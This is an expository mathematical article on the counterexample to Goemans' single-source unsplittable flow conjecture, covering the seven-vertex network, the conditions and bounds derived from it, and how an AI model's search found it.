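| Arc | Cost per unit | Load x(a) | Limit x(a) + 15 |
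|---|---|---|---|
| s → t_1 | 2 | 10 | 25 |
| s → t_2 | 3 | 6 | 21 |
| u → t_3 | 2 | 10 | 25 |
| s → u | 0 | 24 | 39 |
| u → v | 0 | 14 | 29 |
| v → w | 0 | 9 | 24 |
| v → t_1 | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| w → t_2 | 0 | 4 | 19 |
| w → t_3 | 0 | 5 | 20 |

The load on s → u includes all 15 units for t_3, because both routes to t_3 start with this arc. Only three arcs have nonzero cost, so the fractional flow costs 2·10 + 3·6 + 2·10 = 58.

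### Any two free routes are one unit too many

At these prices, sending a whole shipment along its paid route costs 30 (15·2 for t_1 and t_3, 10·3 for t_2). An unsplittable flow therefore costs 30 times the number of paid routes it uses. If it costs at most 58, it uses at most one paid route, so at least two of the three shipments travel free.

With two routes per terminal, there are only eight unsplittable flows:

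| Shipments that travel free | s → u (limit 39) | u → v (limit 29) | v → w (limit 24) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 15 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| t_1 | 30 | 15 | 0 | 60 |
| t_2 | 25 | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| t_3 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 60 |
| t_1 and t_2 | 40 | 25 | 10 | 30 |
| t_1 and t_3 | 30 | 30 | 15 | 30 |
| t_2 and t_3 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 30 |
| all three | 40 | 40 | 25 | 0 |

Each pair of free shipments exceeds the limit on a different arc by exactly one unit. The six arcs outside the chain cannot go over their limits, because each carries goods for a single terminal and no demand exceeds 15. So only the first four flows are admissible, and the cheapest of them costs 60.

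Anyone can check this by hand, but Ramos and colleagues also checked it with the proof assistant Isabelle. Their entry in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a library of proofs checked by Isabelle, is dated 22 July 2026, the day of Rybin's announcement. Because the easiest mistake in such an argument would be to overlook a route, the formal proof starts from only the list of arcs and shows that every path from the source to a terminal is one of the six in the first table. It then shows that every unsplittable flow within the limits uses at least two paid routes and costs at least 60. Ramos and colleagues used AI to help write the proof, but its correctness depends only on Isabelle's check.

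### Probabilities that add up to more than 1

If the convex-combination form of the conjecture held for x, we could pick an admissible flow at random so that the average load on every arc a is x(a). In x, the arc s → t_1 carries 10 of the 15 units bound for t_1 and nothing else, so the shipment to t_1 would have to take its paid route with probability 2/3 and its free route with probability 1/3. Similarly, the shipments to t_2 and t_3 would have to take their free routes with probabilities 2/5 and 1/3.

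No two shipments can travel free at the same time, so these probabilities can add up to at most 1, but their sum is 1/3 + 2/5 + 1/3 = 16/15.

We can represent each unsplittable flow by a corner (y_1, y_2, y_3) of a cube, where y_i is 1 if shipment i travels free and 0 otherwise. The admissible corners are (0,0,0), (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). Their weighted averages fill the tetrahedron in which no coordinate is negative and y_1 + y_2 + y_3 ≤ 1, which Ge and colleagues call the conflict polytope. The fractional flow corresponds to the point (1/3, 2/5, 1/3), which lies just outside the tetrahedron because its coordinates sum to 16/15.

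The prices come from this face. Every admissible flow y uses at least two paid routes, which in terms of loads means

y(s → t_1)/15 + y(s → t_2)/10 + y(u → t_3)/15 ≥ 2.

For x, the left-hand side is only 29/15. Multiplying both sides by 30 turns the coefficients into the unit costs 2, 3 and 2, the left-hand side into 58, and the right-hand side into 60.

### Why it takes three conflicts

Two conflicts would not have been enough. Let α_i be the share of demand d_i that x sends along the free route, and suppose that t_i and t_j overload some arc when both travel free. In x, their free goods already take up α_i·d_i + α_j·d_j on that arc, so

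d_i + d_j > α_i·d_i + α_j·d_j + d_max.

If d_j is the smaller demand, then

(α_i + α_j)·d_j ≤ α_i·d_i + α_j·d_j < d_i + d_j − d_max ≤ d_j,

and so α_i + α_j is less than 1. Each conflict on its own is therefore compatible with the fractional shares.

Suppose that t_2 conflicts with t_1 and with t_3, but t_1 and t_3 can travel free together. We draw a random number between 0 and 1. The shipment to t_1 travels free if the number is below α_1, the shipment to t_3 if it is below α_3, and the shipment to t_2 if it is above 1 − α_2. Each shipment to t_i then travels free with probability α_i, and the shipment to t_2 never travels free at the same time as either of the others. The fractional flow is therefore an average of admissible flows, and the conjecture holds for it.

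If all three pairs conflict, this method would need three separate stretches of the interval from 0 to 1, with lengths α_1, α_2 and α_3. In Rybin's instance, any two of these stretches fit in the interval, but all three together do not. The same thing happens with any odd cycle of conflicts. For instance, if five shipments form a ring and neighbours conflict, at most two can travel free, but shares of just under one half satisfy each conflict taken separately and add up to almost 2.5.

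### Why the paid routes start where they do

The difficulty is to create three conflicts while keeping the sum of the shares above 1. A small free share helps to create conflicts because it leaves the chain with little spare room, but it also reduces the sum.

Suppose all three terminals could either use or avoid the same arc, and every pair overloaded it. Let A be the total amount of free goods on this arc. Then A + d_max < d_i + d_j for every pair. Since no demand exceeds d_max, A would be smaller than every demand. The shares α_i would then add up to at most A divided by the smallest demand, which is less than 1.

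Rybin's network avoids this by staggering the routes. On s → u, only t_1 and t_2 have a choice, because t_3 always uses this arc. On v → w, only t_2 and t_3 have a choice. The only arc where all three have a choice is u → v.

If we move the start of t_3's paid arc from u to s, the example is no longer a counterexample. The load on s → u is then only 14, and its limit is 29. The shipments to t_1 and t_2 together put 25 on the arc, so both can travel free, at a total cost of 30.

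Ge and colleagues studied such variations by deleting the three arcs with nonzero cost, which leaves a tree with a single route to each terminal. They then considered every way of adding at most one new arc into each terminal from an earlier vertex on its route, skipping at least one junction. With one or two new arcs, Goemans' conjecture holds for all demands, flows and costs, since at most one pair of shipments can conflict. There are 12 essentially different ways to add three arcs, and the conjecture can fail only for Rybin's arrangement.

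### Which numbers work

For this network, Ge and colleagues determined exactly when the conjecture fails. Let a, b and c be the amounts that x sends along the free routes to t_1, t_2 and t_3. Some choice of costs gives a counterexample if and only if

d_1 + d_2 > a + b + d_max,

d_1 + d_3 > a + b + c + d_max,

d_2 + d_3 > b + c + d_max, and

a/d_1 + b/d_2 + c/d_3 > 1.

The first three inequalities are the conflicts on s → u, u → v and v → w, and the last one means that x lies outside the tetrahedron. In Rybin's instance they are 25 > 24, 30 > 29, 25 > 24 and 16/15 > 1.

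Costs don't appear in these conditions because one can always choose them in the same way. If the chain is free and terminal i's paid arc costs 1/d_i per unit, sending a whole shipment along its paid route costs 1. An admissible flow then costs at least 2, while x costs 3 minus the sum of the free shares. Other costs may also work, but only for flows x where these work too.

The conditions also restrict the demands. The smallest demand must be at t_2, in the middle of the staggered arrangement. Let ρ be the smallest demand divided by the largest, and σ the middle one divided by the largest. A counterexample exists if and only if ρ lies strictly between 1/2 and 1 and

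σ > ρ²/(3ρ − ρ² − 1).

With a largest demand of 15 and a smallest of 10, the right-hand side is 4/5, so the third demand must be more than 12. No other value of ρ gives a threshold below 4/5, so the middle demand must always be more than 80 per cent of the largest. The smallest must be more than half the largest.

ChatGPT, which Ge and colleagues had given these theorems, found a simple recipe for whole-number examples:

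a = d_1 − d_2, b = 2d_2 − d_max − 1, c = d_3 − d_2.

Each pair of free shipments then exceeds its limit by exactly one unit, and the only remaining conditions are that the amounts are positive and the shares add up to more than 1. Rybin's amounts of 5, 4 and 5 fit this pattern. So do amounts of 2, 4 and 2 with demands of 9, 7 and 9, where the shares add up to 64/63. The end demands can also differ, as in an example with demands of 15, 12 and 16.

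The increase in cost is always modest on this network. In Rybin's instance, the cheapest admissible flow costs about 3.4 per cent more than x. Ge and colleagues show that the shares can add up to almost 4 − ρ − 1/ρ − ρ/σ. This expression is largest, at about 1.17, when the end demands are equal and ρ is 1/√2. If all paid routes cost the same, the increase in cost can therefore approach but not exceed 9.4 per cent.

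### Counterexamples without a triangle

Larger networks can violate the conjecture in other ways. In one of the examples that Ge and colleagues obtained from ChatGPT, the free chain runs from s through u, v and w to x (here a vertex), and there are four terminals. Sending a whole shipment along any paid route costs 780.

| Terminal | Demand | Free route leaves the chain at | Paid route leaves the chain at | Units on the free route |
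|---|---|---|---|---|
| t_1 | 13 | w | u | 3 |
| t_2 | 12 | v | u | 11 |
| t_3 | 10 | x | s | 7 |
| t_4 | 13 | x | v | 2 |

The shipments to t_1 and t_4 cannot both travel free, since they would put 26 units on v → w, where the limit is 25. The shipments to t_3 and t_4 cannot both travel free either, since they would put 23 units on w → x, where the limit is 22. These are the only conflicting pairs, and two conflicts do not form a cycle. But the shipments to t_1, t_2 and t_3 also conflict as a group. Any two of them can travel free, but if all three did, u → v would carry all four shipments, because both routes to t_4 use that arc. The total would be 48 units, and the limit is 47.

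So at most two of the four shipments can travel free in an admissible flow, while the free shares in the fractional flow add up to 1561/780, slightly more than 2. The fractional flow therefore costs 1559, and the cheapest admissible flow costs 1560.

Ge and colleagues then had ChatGPT search trees with three to five terminals and at most 12 vertices, adding one paid arc for each terminal. There are 10,045 essentially different networks of this kind, and the search found counterexamples on 2,535 of them:

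| Terminals | Networks | Networks with a counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 44 | 6 |
| 4 | 782 | 212 |
| 5 | 9,219 | 2,317 |

A separate program used exact arithmetic to check every unsplittable flow in each example. The search covered all the networks but not all possible demands and flows, so the last column may be too low. All six three-terminal networks have the same pattern of conflicts as Rybin's. With four or five terminals, about a quarter of the networks gave a counterexample.

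### Encoding any set of conflicts

Five days after Rybin's announcement, Koyar Afrasyab showed in *Independence-System Realisations in Single-Source Unsplittable Flow* that limits on loads can enforce almost any rule about which shipments may travel free together. The only requirements are that each shipment may travel free on its own and that any part of a permitted group is also permitted.

Each main terminal gets a private chain of free arcs from s and a direct paid arc. For every smallest forbidden group F, Afrasyab adds an auxiliary terminal, whose shipment can be routed through the chain of any member of F but must cross one particular arc there. All demands are 1. If every member of F uses its free chain, the auxiliary shipment shares one of these arcs with a member, and the arc carries 2 units. The fractional load there is 1/4 + 1/|F|, where |F| is the number of members, so the limit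 is at most 1.75. If some member takes its paid arc instead, the auxiliary shipment can use that member's chain.

Encoding a triangle, or any other awkward pattern, does not automatically produce a counterexample. It cannot produce one with equal demands, since Goemans' conjecture is true for them. The conflicts are real, but an auxiliary shipment can also travel along the early part of a main terminal's chain. Whose goods are on an arc can't be determined from its load, so averages of admissible flows can reproduce x in ways that can't be seen from the free shares alone.

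Afrasyab also adjusted the demands and costs for odd cycles of conflicts and calculated the allowance needed to preserve the cost. It is just under 3/4 of d_max for a triangle and just under 2/3 for a cycle of five, and it approaches 1/2 for long cycles. These examples are all consistent with Goemans' conjecture, which allows a full d_max. This kind of borrowing is impossible in Rybin's network because each terminal has only two routes and its paid arc carries no other terminal's goods.

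### How the example fits with the earlier theorems

None of the theorems that proved special cases of the conjecture applies to Rybin's instance. Skutella's theorem requires demands that divide one another, and 10 does not divide 15. If t_2 needed 5 or 15 units, the theorem would rule out a counterexample for any flow and costs. The scheduling theorem covers networks in which a route has only one arc that other shipments may share, but the free route to t_2 has three such arcs.

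The theorem on series-parallel networks doesn't apply either. If we ignore the arcs' directions, each terminal is a point in the middle of a link, between s and v for t_1, s and w for t_2, and u and w for t_3. Together with the chain, these links join every pair of the vertices s, u, v and w, forming the complete graph K_4 with extra points on some of its links. No series-parallel network contains such a graph.

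The network is planar because K_4 can be drawn without crossings, as a triangle with a point in the middle joined to its corners. Goemans' conjecture is therefore false even for planar networks. Traub and colleagues proved that an allowance of 2d_max is sufficient for planar networks. Here that allowance would be 30, enough for all three shipments to travel free.

### How large must the allowance be?

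Rybin's instance needs an allowance far smaller than 30. Raising the allowance from 15 to 16 lets any two shipments travel free, and the cost drops to 30. The example shows only that an allowance below 16/15 of d_max (about 1.067·d_max) cannot always preserve the cost.

Other numbers on the same network give a stronger bound. Let the end demands be 1 and the middle demand β, and let the free amounts be r, b and r. If we replace d_max by a general allowance λ in the inequalities of Ge and colleagues, the cost must rise as long as

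λ < 1 + β − r − b, λ < 2 − 2r − b, and 2r + b/β > 1.

Small values of r and b leave less room on the chain and so force a larger allowance, but the last condition limits how small they can be. In the borderline case, b = β(1 − 2r), and the first two bounds become

1 + r(2β − 1) and 2 − β − 2r(1 − β).

For β between 1/2 and 1, the first increases with r and the second decreases. They meet at r = 1 − β, where both equal

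1 + (1 − β)(2β − 1).

This is largest when β = 3/4, which gives 1 + (1/4)·(1/2) = 9/8. The demands are then in the ratio 4:3:4.

At this point the free shares add up to exactly 1 and the cost can be preserved, so b must be slightly larger. Suppose the demands are 8k, 6k and 8k, the free amounts are 2k, 3k + 1 and 2k, and the paid arcs cost 3, 4 and 3 per unit. The cost then rises unless the allowance is at least 9k − 1, which is 9/8 − 1/(8k) times d_max.

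| Demands | Free amounts | Cost of x | Cheapest admissible flow | Smallest sufficient allowance, divided by d_max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16, 12, 16 | 4, 7, 4 | 92 | 96 | 1.0625 |
| 80, 60, 80 | 20, 31, 20 | 476 | 480 | 1.1125 |
| 800, 600, 800 | 200, 301, 200 | 4,796 | 4,800 | 1.1238 |

As the required allowance approaches 9/8, the relative difference in cost shrinks towards zero.

Unequal end demands don't increase the bound. In terms of ρ and σ, the same calculation gives a bound of ρ(3 − ρ − ρ/σ), which is largest when σ = 1 and ρ = 3/4. The smallest allowance that is always enough on Rybin's network is therefore 9/8·d_max.

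The larger networks that Ge and colleagues describe in detail need smaller allowances of 10/9, 14/13 and 25/24 of d_max. Bérczi and colleagues also get 9/8 in their counterexample to the two-sided conjecture without costs, and the terminals in their gadgets also have demands close to 4:3:4. But their bound depends on lower limits, so it doesn't show that preserving the cost requires more room above x(a). There seems to be no published lower bound above 9/8 for the version with costs and only upper limits. So for planar networks, the smallest allowance that always preserves the cost lies between 9/8·d_max and 2d_max.

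## Why did the conjecture stay open for so long?

Rybin's network allows only eight unsplittable flows, so one can check in a few minutes that it refutes Goemans' conjecture, but finding it took about 26 and a half years. Ge and colleagues report that people responding to Rybin's announcement asked why nobody had found such a small example earlier and whether a systematic search could have been more efficient.

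### Most of the effort went into proofs

Researchers who wrote about the conjecture before 2026 mostly worked as if it were true. When Traub and colleagues proved their planar theorems in 2023, they called them "a further positive sign" for Goemans' conjecture and for both versions of the two-sided conjecture. Rybin's planar network has since refuted Goemans' conjecture and the two-sided conjecture with costs. The version without costs is true for planar networks, but a separate, non-planar counterexample refuted it in general in August 2026. The planar theorem with costs was weak evidence because it used an allowance of 2d_max, and such a statement can be true while the same statement with d_max is false.

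Some results looked close to a proof. As Traub and colleagues recount, Martens, Salazar and Skutella showed in 2007 that every fractional flow is a convex combination of unsplittable flows with rounded demands. Each flow may change a demand by a factor of up to 2, but the demands average to their original values over the combination. If every flow in the combination carried the original demands, this would prove Goemans' conjecture.

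In October 2025, nine months before the counterexample, Swamy and colleagues wrote that "extensive work" had brought "only limited progress". They did not suggest that the conjecture might be false. Their paper worked out what would follow from the two-sided conjecture, though they added "(if true)" when they called it the more ambitious one to prove.

Cho and Wein had part of the idea behind the counterexample, but they used it to try to prove the conjecture. In their abstract arrangement of bins, as in Rybin's counterexample, conflicts between routes make splitting the shipments cheaper than keeping them whole. They wanted to know which properties of real networks would rule out such arrangements, since that might have rescued their proof. Asking whether some real network contains a similar arrangement would have pointed towards a counterexample. For future work, they suggested another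 proof strategy, in which the 1999 algorithm would pick cycles that don't raise the cost.

No computer search for a counterexample seems to have been published before 2026. The computational work that Traub and colleagues mention consists of practical tests of approximation algorithms. Such tests could hardly have refuted the conjecture, because an algorithm that returns a high-cost flow may have missed a lower-cost one. Somebody may have searched and found nothing, and a failed search is hard to publish. Still, the absence is striking because Skutella, who first published the conjecture, used a computer to search several hundred million rings when he disproved a conjecture of Schrijver, Seymour and Winkler about ring loading.

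Effort was also one-sided on Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, another problem that AI settled in 2026. It concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that experts largely agreed with Erdős and had spent more effort on proving his conjecture than on disproving it. But that counterexample required a long and tedious construction in high dimensions, which would have put off even those who were looking for one. The counterexample to Goemans' conjecture has only seven vertices, so it posed no comparable obstacle.

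### How small is the target?

Ge and colleagues argue that the example is much harder to find than its size suggests. Seven vertices allow 42 arcs, one in each direction between every pair, and therefore 2^42 sets of arcs. If the vertices have a fixed order and arcs may only point forward, which rules out directed cycles, there are still 21 possible arcs and 2^21 sets, or about 2.1 million.

Ge and colleagues then suppose that the searcher has Rybin's network and knows that only the three paid arcs need nonzero costs. The searcher must still choose the demands, the fractional flow and the costs. To compare volumes, they divide all demands and flow amounts by d_max and scale the costs so that sending all three shipments along their paid routes costs 1 in total. Counterexamples fill about 8.44·10^(−7) of the resulting space, or 1 part in 1.2 million.

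For Rybin's own fractional flow, only about 1 in 222 choices of the three costs reveals that the conjecture fails. By itself, this number explains little, because a computer can try millions of cases. Nobody needs to guess the costs either, since the convex-combination form of the conjecture allows one to test the flow with a linear program.

If we leave the costs out of the calculation by Ge and colleagues, the share rises from 1 in 1.2 million to about 1 in 2,500. If we also fix the demands at 15, 10 and 15, it rises to 1 in 108.

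The search for a counterexample on Rybin's network is finite if we try only whole-number demands from 1 to 9 and, for each terminal, only whole numbers of units on the free route. A terminal with demand d has d + 1 possible amounts, so there are 2 + 3 + … + 10 = 54 choices per terminal and 54³ = 157,464 combinations. The exact conditions that Ge and colleagues found imply that exactly one of these is a counterexample, with demands of 9, 7 and 9 and free amounts of 2, 4 and 2. A program that used none of the theory would only have to check eight unsplittable flows for each combination, and would find the counterexample almost at once.

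So the difficulty lay in choosing the network, but 2.1 million is a manageable number, and simple restrictions reduce it. For example, one can require that no arc leaves a terminal, because a terminal in the middle of a network can always be moved to a new vertex at the end of an extra arc. With three junctions and three terminals, this leaves 18 possible arcs and 262,144 arc sets, many of which differ only in how the vertices are named.

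A real search would have been harder than this count suggests, because many of these networks have more than two routes per terminal, and each additional route means more flows to try. Nobody knew in advance that seven vertices or three terminals would be enough, so a searcher who found nothing at that size could not have told whether the conjecture was true or the networks were too small. Still, the search would have been feasible for anyone who seriously expected a counterexample.

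### Pieces that stop working when joined

Someone who expects a counterexample would probably build it from gadgets, small pieces of network that each enforce one rule. Skutella's proof about the limits of fast algorithms works this way, with a fork for each variable of a logical formula. For Goemans' conjecture, one would design a gadget in which two shipments cannot both take cheap routes, then join several of them until the conflicts contradict the fractional flow.

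Joining pieces is a problem because it creates unplanned routes. If two routes meet at a vertex, a shipment can arrive by the first and leave by the second. The conjecture allows an unsplittable flow to use any path in the network, so unplanned routes can only add to the admissible flows. The fractional loads stay the same, and the added flows make it easier to write those loads as an average of admissible flows.

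*Independence-System Realisations in Single-Source Unsplittable Flow* gives an example of how suddenly this can happen. Five main shipments are arranged in a ring, and neighbours conflict because an auxiliary shipment needs an arc on the free chain of one or the other. The network has 31 vertices, 45 arcs and ten terminals with three paths each. A program checked all 3^10 = 59,049 unsplittable flows.

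| Allowance, divided by d_max | Cost of the fractional flow | Cheapest unsplittable flow |
|---|---|---|
| 7/12 (about 0.58) | 8.873 | 8.882 |
| 79/120 (about 0.66) | 8.873 | at most 5 |

With the smaller allowance, the intended conflicts occur and the cost must rise slightly. With the larger allowance, every auxiliary shipment fits onto an arc in the middle of a main shipment's chain. The auxiliary shipments can then all travel at zero cost along chains meant for the main shipments, while the main shipments use their arcs of cost 1. Goemans' conjecture allows a full d_max, so this network is not a counterexample to it.

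Every arc that leaves the free chain in Rybin's network ends at a terminal, so the network has no unplanned routes. Its three conflicts all come from the same short chain, so a designer who joined one piece for each conflict would be unlikely to find this network.

### Five hours with GPT-5.6 Pro

Rybin's conversation with GPT-5.6 Pro, the OpenAI model that produced the counterexample, is the best record of an actual search. His four prompts contained almost no mathematics. The first named the conjecture, asked for a counterexample to the "general (non-planar) case" and added, "You should do a breakthrough". The second told the model to continue. The third asked for a clear strategy based on a deeper understanding of the problem, and the fourth began "It's enough of partial results".

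The model was prompted only for a counterexample, so it did not have to choose between trying to prove the conjecture and trying to disprove it, a choice that had held others back. The one mathematical hint in the prompts was unhelpful, because the network the model eventually found is planar.

Ge and colleagues reconstructed the search from the public transcript. The model reasoned for about 53, 89, 94 and 88 minutes after the four prompts, or almost five and a half hours in total.

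In the first round, the model designed gadgets and tried to join them. It tested candidates with the convex-combination method, so it did not have to guess costs. It reported testing 7,248 small layered networks and 378 larger random networks without directed cycles, and finding no counterexample. Some arrangements seemed promising but failed once the model accounted for the extra routes created by connecting the gadgets.

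These failures are weak evidence of how rare counterexamples are. Even if all 7,626 tests had used Rybin's network, with random demands and flows, one would expect only about three counterexamples. Tests spread over thousands of other networks could easily produce none. A human programmer who ran a few thousand random trials would therefore not have seriously tested the conjecture either.

In the second and third rounds, the model used its failed attempts to draw more general conclusions. It proved that no counterexample can have equal demands, which specialists already knew, and explained why one of its constructions, which relied on two terminals, could not work. Ge and colleagues read these results as hints that a counterexample would need several unequal demands whose conflicts involve the whole network.

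The seven-vertex network appeared in the fourth round. The model gave the two outer terminals the same demand and the same free share, which left only three numbers to choose without making all the demands equal. It then produced three inequalities that would guarantee a counterexample and picked values that satisfy them. Ge and colleagues later proved that the inequalities are also necessary in this symmetric case.

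The transcript does not show how the model arrived at the network, which was the most important step in finding the counterexample. Ge and colleagues suggest, as one possible interpretation, that repeated failures had narrowed the plausible designs until this one was among the few left. The transcript also does not show why the model put costs on only three arcs, and it has too little detail to check how rigorously the model derived its inequalities. The counterexample is valid despite these gaps.

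Ge and colleagues place the search between brute force and theory. They think a person could have carried out any single step, and that the model's advantage was that it could keep going through so many failures while keeping track of what each one had ruled out. That seems right for the first three rounds. It is harder to tell for the fourth, because the decisive step might have come from elimination, a good guess or an idea that the transcript doesn't show. We also can't tell from one successful conversation how often the same prompts would succeed.

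### Could a person have found it?

Ge and colleagues believe so, and they describe a method that would have led there:

1. Start with a tree, in which every terminal has exactly one route from the source. No counterexample is possible on a tree, because there is nothing to split.
2. Add shortcuts that run from an earlier vertex on a terminal's route straight to the terminal. Each one gives a terminal a second route without creating any unplanned ones.
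3. Write down which combinations of routes the load limits permit, and check whether the fractional shares can lie outside the convex combinations of these.

The second step avoids the problem with gadgets. The third needs only a short list of inequalities, because a terminal matters on an arc only if exactly one of its two routes uses the arc. Every other terminal contributes the same amount to the arc in the fractional and the unsplittable flow. Many networks lead to the same inequalities, so one has to solve each system only once.

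To test the method, Ge and colleagues gave ChatGPT their theory and asked it to fix a tree before choosing shortcuts and numbers. In about 62 minutes it produced the catalogue of 10,045 networks described in the previous section and found counterexamples on about a quarter of them. The catalogue reduces to 572 systems of inequalities, and the networks with counterexamples are built from 94 different tree shapes.

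| Terminals | Systems of inequalities | Systems with a counterexample | Successful tree shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 39 | 19 | 24 |
| 5 | 528 | 306 | 67 |

The last two columns are lower bounds because the search was not exhaustive. The row for three terminals is the best evidence that a person could have found a counterexample. It has only five systems, each with eight combinations of routes, which is few enough to check with pencil and paper, and one of the five yields counterexamples. Ge and colleagues suppose that a researcher who had the method before July 2026 could plausibly have found a counterexample fairly quickly.

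The obvious objection is that they already knew the answer when they designed the method. They obtained their first tree by deleting the paid arcs from Rybin's network, and the rule of adding one shortcut per terminal also matches his example. The 94 shapes show that the method doesn't depend on a lucky choice of tree, but not that anyone would have thought of it without his example.

Ge and colleagues concede much of this. They write that it is "easy to be wise after the event" and that a researcher who failed on a few trees might well have given up. The early results would have been discouraging, since on Rybin's tree the conjecture holds with one or two shortcuts and with 11 of the 12 ways to add three. Someone who expected the conjecture to be true could have taken each of these cases as a small step towards a proof.

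Another experiment gives some evidence of how much the theory helped. Ge and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a counterexample on a network that does not contain Rybin's. In two conversations that included the theory, ChatGPT found new networks with four and five terminals. In a conversation that included only the problem and Rybin's example, it technically met the request but offered no new idea. It returned Rybin's network with the same demands and costs, and with one extra arc inserted before the arcs with nonzero cost to t_1 and t_2.

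The comparison includes only one conversation without the theory. Even with the theory, ChatGPT's first attempt, which used a more loosely worded prompt, extended Rybin's network. All these conversations also began with a known counterexample, so they are not evidence of whether anyone would have tried trees and shortcuts while the conjecture was still open.
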